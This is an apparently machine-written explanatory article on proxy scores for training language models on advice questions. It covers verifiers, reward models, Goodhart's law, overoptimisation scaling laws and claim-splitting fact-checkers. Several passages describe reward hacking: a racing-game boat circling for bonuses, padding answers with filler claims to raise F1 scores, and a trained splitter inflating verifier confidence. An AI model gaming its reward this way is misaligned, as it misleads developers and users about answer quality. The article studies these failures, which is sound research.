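# Using checkable proxies to train and judge AI answers to questions that cannot be checked directly

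## Questions without an answer key and the scores that stand in for one

Developers improve a language model largely by scoring its answers and making the higher-scoring kind more likely. Sums and code are easy to score, because a sum has one correct result and code either passes its tests or fails them. Most requests for advice have no answer key, so developers use a *proxy*, a computable score that stands in for the quality they care about. It may be the share of an answer's factual statements that prove correct, or the answer's agreement with other answers to the same question. Some proxies add information about the world to the training, but others only give the model a new way to raise its score without improving its answers.

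### Training with a key and without one

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) popularised a simple version for reasoning problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. In mathematics, a rule compared the final result with the known one, and in programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. A program or model that decides whether a claim or criterion holds is called a *verifier*. The algorithm then subtracted the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and get 1 while the rest get 0, a right answer comes out at about +1.7 and a wrong one at about −0.6. The actual reward also had a part for correct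 formatting. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any human-written reasoning to imitate at this stage.

The run took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, for a total of more than five million answers, too many for any panel of experts to mark. The answer key also contained information the model lacked. DeepSeek-AI kept learned scorers out of this part of the training because it had seen models exploit them in large runs. It acknowledged that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

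When a question has no answer key, developers usually collect comparisons, in which a person or a model marks the better of two answers. A *reward model* can learn from many such pairs to predict the preference as a number, which RL then uses as its reward. Methods like direct preference optimisation (DPO) skip the reward model and train on the stored pairs. They raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, without computing rewards on new answers during training.

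A model trained with a verifier can match one trained with a reward model at mathematics and still score much lower on open-ended requests. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts, changing only the prompts and the kind of reward. The copy trained on mathematics problems with a rule-based verifier scored 79.8% on a standard mathematics test, and the copy trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 79.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the mathematics-trained copy scored 29.9% and the chat-trained copy 61.2%. A *judge*, a language model that rates or compares whole answers, marks AlpacaEval, so part of this gap arises because training with one learned scorer produces answers that another learned scorer prefers. Some of the gap surely reflects better conversation,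 but the benchmark doesn't show how much reflects sounder advice.

### Four reasons why advice has no key

Take a charity with 40 staff whose director asks a model whether to move to a four-day week on full pay.

Some of the relevant facts can be established, but only with a lot of work. To learn how shorter hours on full pay affect workers' health, Utzet, Soler and colleagues (2026) screened 3,352 titles and abstracts for *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, and ended up with ten articles and five reports. The charity also has to find out facts about itself, such as how much of the week goes on unnecessary meetings. A verifier can establish such facts only if someone pays for a thorough search, since a quick one may return a press release instead of reliable evidence.

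Other parts of the reply address the director's question about whether the staff will still be there in three years. Fan, Schor and colleagues, in *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*, studied 2,896 employees in 141 organisations through a six-month trial, and Utzet and colleagues found little evidence on long-term effects. A forecast about the third year can't be scored until that year, long after the training run that would have used the score.

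Waiting does not settle the comparison the question depends on, because nobody ever observes the alternative course of action. If the charity changes its week and fewer people resign, the number who would have resigned otherwise stays unknown. Armitage, Souter and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, report that staff turnover fell by 57% across the companies in the British trial of 2022, but that figure alone does not show how turnover changed elsewhere. Control groups are the usual remedy, but the evidence from them is limited here. For the international trials, Armitage and colleagues give 285 control employees against 2,896 on shorter hours, and only two of the studies that Utzet and colleagues found assigned groups of workers at random. Even a perfect trial would yield an average over employers, and a single employer's experience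 can differ greatly from it. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) describes a company that dropped its four-day mandate after burnout and secret Friday work, which could happen under almost any average result.

Part of the question also depends on values. Even if the director knew that staff would sleep better and callers would wait a day longer for help, whether that is a good trade would depend on what the charity thinks it owes to each group. A single paragraph of advice can mix facts and values. For example, *Reduce or compress?* (Fleming, 2026) found in British panel data that squeezing the same hours into fewer days was associated with lower wellbeing among women, though having a lot of control over one's schedule weakened the association. Anyone with the data can check that finding, but the data can't determine how much weight a loss to some employees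 should carry against a gain to others.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can pay for missing facts, wait for outcomes, and estimate the missing comparison from similar employers. When the answer depends on values, neither more facts nor more time will settle it. A reply to the director will usually involve all of these problems, and a single score for the whole reply doesn't show which part earned it.

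### Goodhart's law and the history of over-optimisation

The trouble with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes in full. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

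In machine learning, *optimisation pressure* is how strongly training, or any other selection for high scores, pushes a system towards a higher score. *Gaming*, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, means raising the proxy without raising the quality it stands for. A system can do this without any cunning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

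Some loss from using a proxy is unavoidable and fairly harmless. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true quality only 2 points above average. Selecting for higher scores still improves true quality, but only half as fast as the scores rise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked through this case and noted that true quality could never fall as the proxy rose if such noise were the proxy's only error, but it did fall in their experiments.

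At least two mechanisms can turn the discount into a loss. One is heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are rare but still frequent enough to matter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the proxy's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal correlate negatively among the top-scoring cases. Another is what *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers out of the range where the proxy and the quality were correlated.

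The experiments of Gao and colleagues date from the GPT-3 generation of models, so their specific numbers are out of date, but later work adopted their design. Because human labels would have cost too much, a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The team then optimised answers against a proxy, using either RL or *best-of-n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

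Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. The gold score *R* followed

- *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*,
- *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for RL,

where α sets the early gain and β the rate at which exploitation eats it up. With best-of-*n* the gold score therefore peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The team chose this formula on data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it held. A model stood in for the truth throughout, so the curves describe how one network's scores drift from another's. How far either drifts from human judgement is a separate matter. Doing without a reward model offers no escape: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula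 also fits DPO-style training, with win rates assigned by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Also in 2022, Skalse and colleagues asked whether any proxy is safe to optimise without limit. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of behaviour can raise its expected value while lowering that of the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since no plan that scores higher on it is worse for the owner, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. This example assumes that the robot chooses from a fixed list of plans. If it can randomise among its actions in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy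 or the true reward is constant.

This severe result depends on a definition that Skalse and colleagues themselves call arguably too strict. They also point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what concerns developers, under which hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy ends up with lower true reward than the model it started from.

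Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support, repeating the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain grew roughly as the square root of the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the limit set by the data by a factor of only about 1.4. Optimising beyond that limit gains nothing and risks the decline.

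### Why rare errors matter under selection

Even if only 1% of answers can fool a checker, the chance that at least one of 500 independent answers to the same question fools it is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and the expected number is five. With the 16 answers per question that DeepSeek-AI used, the chance would still be about 15%.

The damage this does depends on what else is in the sample. If half of the answers are good and pass, a random pick among those that pass is wrong about one time in fifty. If only one answer in a thousand is good, false passes outnumber true ones by ten to one. If the checker gives graded scores and scores the bad answers it wrongly passes highest, picking the top-scoring answer selects a bad one almost every time.

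RL makes whatever earned the reward more likely, so the 1% may grow during training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, concluded from 58 studies that errors a model can learn to trigger do more harm than random ones, sometimes even when the learnable errors are rare at first.

### Measuring a model and training it

A proxy can be a fair measure of models that never trained on it. If answers with more accurate facts also tend to be more useful, a developer who compares two such models on factual accuracy will often rank their usefulness correctly. Training a model on that score makes it a less reliable guide to usefulness, because the correlation held among answers that nobody had selected for the score.

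Late in R1's training, DeepSeek-AI used a reward model to score answers to general requests. The reward model was trained on preference pairs that another DeepSeek model generated using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. During the stage that included this reward, R1's Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 24.9% to 30.1%. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may reflect more helpful answers and some a closer fit to the marking scheme, and the benchmark score alone cannot separate the two. DeepSeek-AI used the preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training against it could lead to reward hacking.

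Measuring a model with a score and training it on that score differ in degree. A developer who builds ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score also applies optimisation pressure, though far less than a million training samples would.

### A test of dependence on the facts

A useful question about any proxy is whether, and how, the score would change if the facts were different but the models' answers stayed word for word the same. For a mathematics problem, the score would change through the answer key, because a different correct result would mean a different key, and the same answers would earn different rewards.

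An answer to the charity's director might state that turnover fell by 57% in the British trial. If turnover had actually risen, a verifier that reads the trial's report would mark the statement false. A judge that reads only the answer could catch the error only if its training text covered the trial, so it could not catch errors about anything that happened after its training ended. Agreement among ten answers from one model would not change, because the answers themselves would be the same.

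Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give evidence that the distinction matters in practice. In one set of RL runs, they replaced some correct answers in the key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key corrupted. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on less familiar graph problems, got worse once corruption reached 50%. In another set of runs, the team discarded the key and rewarded either the model's confidence in its own answer or agreement with the majority of its own samples. Models rewarded for confidence collapsed in every setting. Majority voting helped only models with extra mathematical pre-training; one general-purpose model improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps, converging towards a single output.

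A score that fails the test can still be useful for a time, because a model may contain knowledge that its typical answer doesn't show, and a vote among its samples can bring that knowledge out. Passing the test guarantees little by itself, since the channel may carry little information or carry other things besides facts. If the charity's director rates the advice, for example, the rating reflects what the director knows about the staff and the budget, but it may also reflect a preference for answers that sound confident.

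## Splitting advice into claims that can be checked

A verifier can look up a turnover figure given in a reply as a reason for the charity to move to a four-day week, but not whether the charity should make the move. Systems that fact-check long answers therefore usually split them into *claims*, single statements that a verifier can check one at a time. Splitting advice also separates the facts from the forecasts and value judgements.

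### From a reply to a list of claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe an extraction program called Claimify. Ordinary code first cuts the answer into sentences. A language model then takes each sentence, together with the question and some of the surrounding text, through three stages:

1. It decides whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could show to be true or false. It drops sentences that contain nothing of the kind and trims mixed sentences to their verifiable part.
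2. It looks for wording with more than one reading. If the context makes one reading clear, it rewrites the sentence accordingly. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
3. It splits what remains into claims that make sense alone. Context that it had to infer goes into square brackets, so anyone checking the claim can see which words the answer did not contain.

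A fact-checker has no use for the dropped material, but in advice that material includes the recommendation itself. A developer who wants to score advice has to keep it and assign every part to some check: evidence that exists now, an outcome that will arrive later, a comparison with other answers, or none. Suppose a model sends the charity's director this invented reply:

> Staff turnover fell by 57% in the British trial. Your staff spend six hours a week in meetings they could drop, so they can do the same work in four days. If you make the change, fewer of them will leave over the next three years. Some callers will wait a day longer for help, but a rested team is worth the delay. I recommend starting in September.

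| Part of the reply, with context restored | Kind | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff turnover fell by 57% [across the companies in the British four-day-week trial of 2022] | Fact | Evidence now |
| [The charity's] staff spend six hours a week in meetings they could drop | Fact, with some judgement in "could" | Evidence now, if the charity shares its calendars |
| [Because of those six hours] they can do the same work in four days | Inference | Comparison with other answers |
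| Fewer staff will leave over the next three years [than if the charity keeps five days] | Forecast and comparison | Departures in three years' time; nobody will observe the alternative |
| Some callers will wait a day longer | Forecast | Outcome, soon after the change |
| The wait is a fair price for a rested team | Value judgement | None |
| [The charity should] start in September | Recommendation | None |

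A verifier could check only the first two parts today, and it would need private records to check the second. A fact-check score for this reply would depend almost entirely on one number from one trial.

### How accurate the extraction is

Metropolitansky and Larson tested four extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, throughout. They first measured how many of the extracted claims followed from their source. The figure was 99.0% for Claimify, 99.2% for a cautious method called VeriScore, and 89.1% for the weakest method. They also measured how much of the verifiable content the claims covered. Claimify captured 87.6% of it, but VeriScore captured only 56.1%. A false statement that is never extracted as a claim doesn't lower an answer's score, so a method like VeriScore can make a bad answer look better than it is, even when the claims it extracts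 are faithful to the answer.

Restoring context is harder to test, because a claim can look complete and still lead to the wrong verdict when someone searches for evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which a guest supports government regulations. Shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim may be judged false because Smith opposed regulation in another field. They therefore wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the missing context changed the verdict for 11.5% of Claimify's claims.

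Chatbots give much of their advice in bulleted lists, which are particularly hard to split into claims. A bullet such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be a recommendation or a report of what some company has done, and only the line that introduces the list shows which.

More recent results look better, at least in veterinary medicine. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a checker for answers in that field, examined 120 segments by hand and found problems in 11, five of which slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores very little.

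No rule determines where to stop splitting. As Metropolitansky and Larson point out, a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split until one of the claims is that California exists. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that averaged from 1.7 to 22.9 claims per passage. The number of claims affects any score that counts them. A reply with one true sentence and one false one scores 50% if each yields one claim, but 83% if the true sentence yields five and the false one still yields one.

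### What a list of claims leaves out

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) looked at passages that a verifier judged correctly as a whole but wrongly once they were split into claims. They sorted the faults into four kinds: missing context, ambiguity, too many fragments, and altered meaning. Missing context includes lost logical relations, such as causes and contrasts, and in advice the argument depends on those relations.

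Splitting the sample reply into a list of claims would hide a bad inference. The reply says that staff spend six hours a week in avoidable meetings, so they can fit their work into four days. The first statement may well be true, and the second may be too. But in a 37.5-hour week, dropping a day removes 7.5 hours, and cutting the meetings frees only six. A verifier that checks each statement separately could find evidence for both and miss that the second doesn't follow from the first.

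Some links between claims are themselves facts, and an extraction program can keep them. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a company that buys two start-ups as part of a move into healthcare. The program makes the purchases one sub-claim and the link to healthcare another. It uses both to gather evidence, but gives its verdict on the whole claim. Magomere and colleagues have the model list causal, temporal and comparative relations before it splits a sentence. Neither method captures the step from a turnover figure to "Start in September", because that step spans the whole reply and depends partly on how much the charity values its callers' time.

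Splitting also removes emphasis. A reply that praises the four-day week for five paragraphs and mentions only in its last line that the evidence comes from short trials yields the same claims as one that opens with that warning. A developer could weight the claims by importance, but a judge may rate importance poorly. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) asked a judge to score how relevant each checking question was to a claim, and nearly every question got about 0.9, even those only loosely related to it. They switched to removing one question at a time and checking whether the judge still reached the correct verdict. The full form of that test needs a known correct verdict, which advice doesn't have.

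The most serious loss concerns what the reply never mentioned. Take a second invented reply to the director:

> You asked whether your staff will still be here in three years. Staff turnover fell by 57% across the companies in the British trial of 2022. In a study of 141 organisations, employees' wellbeing improved after the switch. Your staff would have three days off a week instead of two. I recommend making the change.

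Every checkable statement in the reply is true, but the director will reasonably conclude from it that a four-day week keeps staff for three years. The reply leaves out that the study covered only six months and that evidence on long-term effects is scarce, and it gives no turnover figure for employers that kept five days. A verifier would pass all of its claims because the reply never states the misleading conclusion.

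Formal methods produce results that a second program can check, such as proofs. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, takes up an objection by Chan and colleagues that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. The survey accepts this as a real limit on the field. Soundness depends on what the words mean rather than on what a reader takes from them, so proving every claim in the reply above would not make it better advice.

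Kekatos and colleagues also found no criterion, in the 121 works they reviewed, under which splitting a claim into parts preserves truth. They caution that this doesn't prove none exists. They add that even a split that preserved truth might not preserve what the original wording implied. They also note that filling in names and pronouns leaves other gaps, such as the period, population and measure a claim refers to. In the sample reply, "the British trial" is easy to expand, but the expanded claim still doesn't give the period over which turnover fell.

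A claim can also lack support as a whole even when each of its parts is true. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), Dey and Collomosse describe verdicts based on documents that each support one part of a claim but do not describe the same event. If turnover fell in one trial and output held steady in another, a verifier that checks each part separately could approve the statement that a trial cut turnover without hurting output, though no trial showed both. Dey and Collomosse's late-stage check catches some of these verdicts, but they leave unsolved the cases in which omitted context defeats the support.

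### When splitting helps a verifier and when it hurts

These losses might be worth accepting if splitting made the verdicts more accurate. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the main reason to expect this. When a verifier checks a three-part claim as a whole, strong evidence for two parts can outweigh evidence against the third. Checking each part separately exposes the false one.

On the other side, every extra part is another chance to make a mistake. Hu and colleagues write the net effect as

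gain = *A*(*k*<sub>d</sub>)(1 − *E*) − *A*(*k*<sub>o</sub>)(1 − *e*<sub>r</sub>),

where *A*(*k*) is the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity *k*, *k*<sub>o</sub> is the complexity of the original and *k*<sub>d</sub> that of the parts. The term *e*<sub>r</sub> is the error from searching for evidence once, and *E* is the combined error from splitting and from searching for every part. Suppose *E* is 15% and *e*<sub>r</sub> is 5%. A weak verifier that is right 60% of the time on whole texts and 80% on parts improves from 57% to 68%. A strong one that goes from 88% to 90% ends up worse off, falling from about 84% to 77%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error terms, so the formula explains their results but could not have predicted them.

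The results do fit it. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%. On claims from Wikipedia, splitting with the popular FActScore prompt raised a weak verifier's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% and lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to 71.1%. In another experiment, they built passages of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of parts. They scored the verdicts by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Splitting single sentences into nine parts lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.85, while splitting eight-sentence passages into three parts raised it from 0.68 to 0.80.

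Other work also found little benefit from splitting claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking short claims in parts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into sub-questions made verification worse, mainly because some of the questions led the model to side issues. All these verifiers are now old. If the pattern holds, current models would gain little accuracy from splitting a short claim, though a long reply may still be too much to judge at once.

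Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that earlier results conflicted because the parts had not come with their own evidence. They took 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then judged the rumours under several conditions:

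| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with human labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

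The labels matter at least as much as matching evidence to parts, which Akhter and colleagues stress. Without the labels, splitting with matched evidence did slightly worse than not splitting. The best score is an upper limit, because the model was given the correct verdict on every part. Nobody marks evidence by hand for each part of an ordinary chatbot reply, so a working system is closer to the conditions with repeated evidence. In a second dataset, MMM-Fact, which had neither labels for the parts nor matched evidence, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

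Dey and Collomosse attribute the lost accuracy to rigid splitting. They had models divide each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each. On FEVER, a benchmark of short claims, this cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma2-9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. Their fix keeps the evidence for each part but has the model compare it with the full claim before giving a verdict. This brought Gemma back up to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset in which splitting had lowered accuracy, the fix recovered 53.2% of the loss.

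Their study also gives a reason to split claims even when doing so lowers accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B judged claims in the DP dataset directly, its accuracy was 67.4%, but the text it cited implied the claim in only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts. With splitting and the repair, that share rose to 68.1%, while accuracy fell to 53.8%. A director who wants to see why a system approved a statement may prefer the checker that splits claims, although it is wrong more often.

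The best size for a part also depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a small network to decide when to split a claim further. They had no correct labels for the new parts, so they rewarded a rise in the verifier's confidence, which correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88). On claims of two or four facts from the search assistant Perplexity, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

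On claims from ChatGPT, however, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. When those claims contained four facts each, the trained splitter produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy of the five methods tested, under all three ways of prompting the verifier. This is a small case of gaming inside the fact-checker, although the rival methods may look better than they were, because half of their accuracy scores on these claims are exactly 0.835, as if the verifier had rejected every claim.

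Magomere and colleagues instead rewarded their splitter when the verifier's verdict matched a known correct label, and added a checklist for the quality of the parts. Their method's F1 score, averaged over both verdicts, was 5.84 points higher than that of Lu and colleagues' method, though the two systems also used different verifiers. The labels make this reward depend on the facts, but someone has to supply those labels.

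### Rewriting the question so that it can be graded

A developer can also rewrite the question instead of splitting the answer. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this because judges grade open questions less consistently. Its judges disagreed on 12.1% of gradings for the most closed questions and 17.6% for the most open. Several strong models answer the original question, and a program extracts the key points from their answers. The program then picks one or two of these points and writes a scenario in which they form the only correct core answer. Another model writes the grading criteria. The team keeps only questions that the model in training passes 20% to 50% of the time, because the model learns nothing from questions it always passes or always fails.

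One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple narrower version of the question asked for the upper limit in a particular medical society's 2018 guideline. Every sampled answer failed all six criteria, so RL had no better answer to reinforce. The scenario version put the model in the role of a sports medicine consultant whose patient, an Olympic powerlifter, has a morning testosterone reading of 1,450 ng/dL. Ten of its thirteen criteria separated better answers from worse ones.

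Training on the rewritten questions improved results by the usual measure. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 before RL, 68.6 after RL on the original questions and 76.5 after RL on the rewritten ones. The test prompts were in their original form, so the benefit carried over to ordinary requests, although a judge assigned these scores too.

But in the powerlifter's case, the user wanted to know which levels are safe, while the two criteria that Zhang and colleagues print concern the causes of a high reading, natural or otherwise. The instructions require each new question to be a narrower version of the old one, and a question about causes hardly meets that requirement.

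The charity's question, "Should we move to a four-day week on full pay?", could easily change in the same way, becoming "A charity with 40 staff runs a helpline five days a week. Name two ways to keep it open if everyone works four days." A judge can grade that, and a model may learn something useful about rotas from it. But the new question assumes the move will happen, so the grade can't show whether the model would have been right to advise against it. The key points also come from other models' answers, so if those models share a mistake about helplines, a model that gets it right will lose marks.

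## Checking the claims against evidence

One claim in the sample replies is that staff turnover fell by 57% across the companies in the British four-day-week trial of 2022. To check it, a fact-checking pipeline turns the claim into a search query, retrieves documents or extracts from them, and has a language model compare these with the claim and label the claim, usually as "supported" or "unsupported". The pipeline then combines the labels for all the claims into a score for the whole reply.

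### From Wikipedia to web search

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave this design its standard form in *FActScore*. They had models write biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Their score is the share of claims that the chosen source supports. It rests on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims are equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but advice fits all three poorly.

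Human annotators, paid $4 per biography, found support for 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims and 71.5% of those from the search assistant Perplexity. The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and prompts a language model to label it true or false. For each of the three systems tested, the best variant's score was within two percentage points of the human score, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. As a verifier, ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a small Llama-based model, but its overall score was further from the human score for two of the three systems because it mostly erred in one direction, accepting unsupported claims. Errors that cancel out do little harm when a developer is ranking models, but they still distort training when each answer is rewarded separately.

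Wikipedia covers few of the topics people seek advice on. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) uses Google Search instead and can run several searches for one claim. It also rewrites claims so that each makes sense on its own, drops those it classifies as irrelevant, and measures how complete the answer is.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in an answer, including statements such as "I am 1000% better". VeriScore extracts only claims about particular events or states, and skips advice and opinions. It reads a few neighbouring sentences while extracting, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Raters preferred its claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. Its search is also simpler than SAFE's. It uses the claim itself as the query, and the verifier sees only the titles and short snippets of up to ten results. Researchers still use the method, for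 example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5.

### Precision and recall

If the evidence supports *S* of the *N* claims extracted from an answer, the answer's *factual precision* is *P* = *S*/*N*. A short answer can have high precision and still leave out important information. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession.

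Recall measures how much of what an answer should contain is actually there. VeriScore, like SAFE, estimates it by counting:

*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1) and *F*<sub>1</sub>@*K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Here *K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in answers of the same kind, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday conversations with ChatGPT. If the evidence supports none of the claims, the score is zero.

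Another approach compares the answer with a reference list of facts. *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of listed facts that the answer's claims cover, alone or together. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds the list from documents retrieved for the question and accounts for each fact's importance.

Suppose a reply to the charity's director contains four checkable claims. A search confirms that turnover fell by 57% in the British trial and that wellbeing improved in a study of 141 organisations. The third claim, that this study lasted three years, is false; it lasted six months. The fourth claim, that the charity's staff spend six hours a week in meetings they could drop, is true, but only the charity's own calendars show it. Let *K* be 8, and let the reference list contain five facts: the two that the search confirmed, the study's real length, the lack of long-term evidence and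 the small number of randomised studies.

Now add six *filler claims*, true statements that do not help to answer the question, such as that a week has seven days:

| Score | Original reply | With six filler claims |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2/4 = 50% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Recall by counting, *K* = 8 | 2/8 = 25% | 8/8 = 100% |
| *F*<sub>1</sub>@8 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Recall on the reference list | 2/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% |

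Filler raises both parts of *F*<sub>1</sub>@*K*, although the director learns nothing from it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours longer answers. Filler doesn't affect recall on the reference list, but the quality of that list depends on the documents used to build it. If the search finds only press releases about successful trials, the list won't include the lack of long-term evidence.

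### True claims that no search result supports

Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using search results. The evidence supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and was inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class. The search results included evidence against only 16 of the 144 claims in that class, the nine contradicted ones and seven for which the results conflicted. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Even an extensive manual search found no evidence for or against it.

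*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that, where two human annotators agreed, the verifier VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Treating the verifier's label as the truth therefore penalises some correct statements.

This problem affects advice more than biographies, because good advice often depends on unpublished facts. In the reply above, deleting the true claim about the charity's meetings raises precision from 50% to 67%, as much as deleting the false claim about the study's length. Training on this score therefore rewards a model for replacing facts about the charity with well-documented facts about other employers, which may be less useful to the director.

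A developer could give the verifier the charity's calendars and budget as additional evidence. Leaving unverifiable claims out of the count takes less work, but then a model could improve its score by making false claims that are too vague or too local to check.

### Checkers that choose their own searches

Newer systems often let one model decide what to look up. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that, at each step, sends a query, opens a page or stops with a verdict. It averages nine searches and page visits per claim, with a limit of 30. The verdict is "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". Wang and colleagues specify that "not enough information" does not mean the claim is false. Models find this verdict hard to learn. In the RL stage, the training signal from such claims faded almost to zero until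 the team gave them 1.5 times the normal weight.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on six benchmarks. GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Benchmark | OpenFC | GPT-5.4 with search | GPT-5.4 without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 89.9 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| QuanTemp++ (numerical claims) | 86.9 | 65.2 | 44.1 |
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 75.4 | 77.0 | 53.4 |
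| ClaimPlus (recent claims) | 65.6 | 66.9 | 51.3 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 57.3 | 55.9 | 61.5 |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 47.2 | 45.6 | 48.6 |
| Average | 70.4 | 65.0 | 56.3 |

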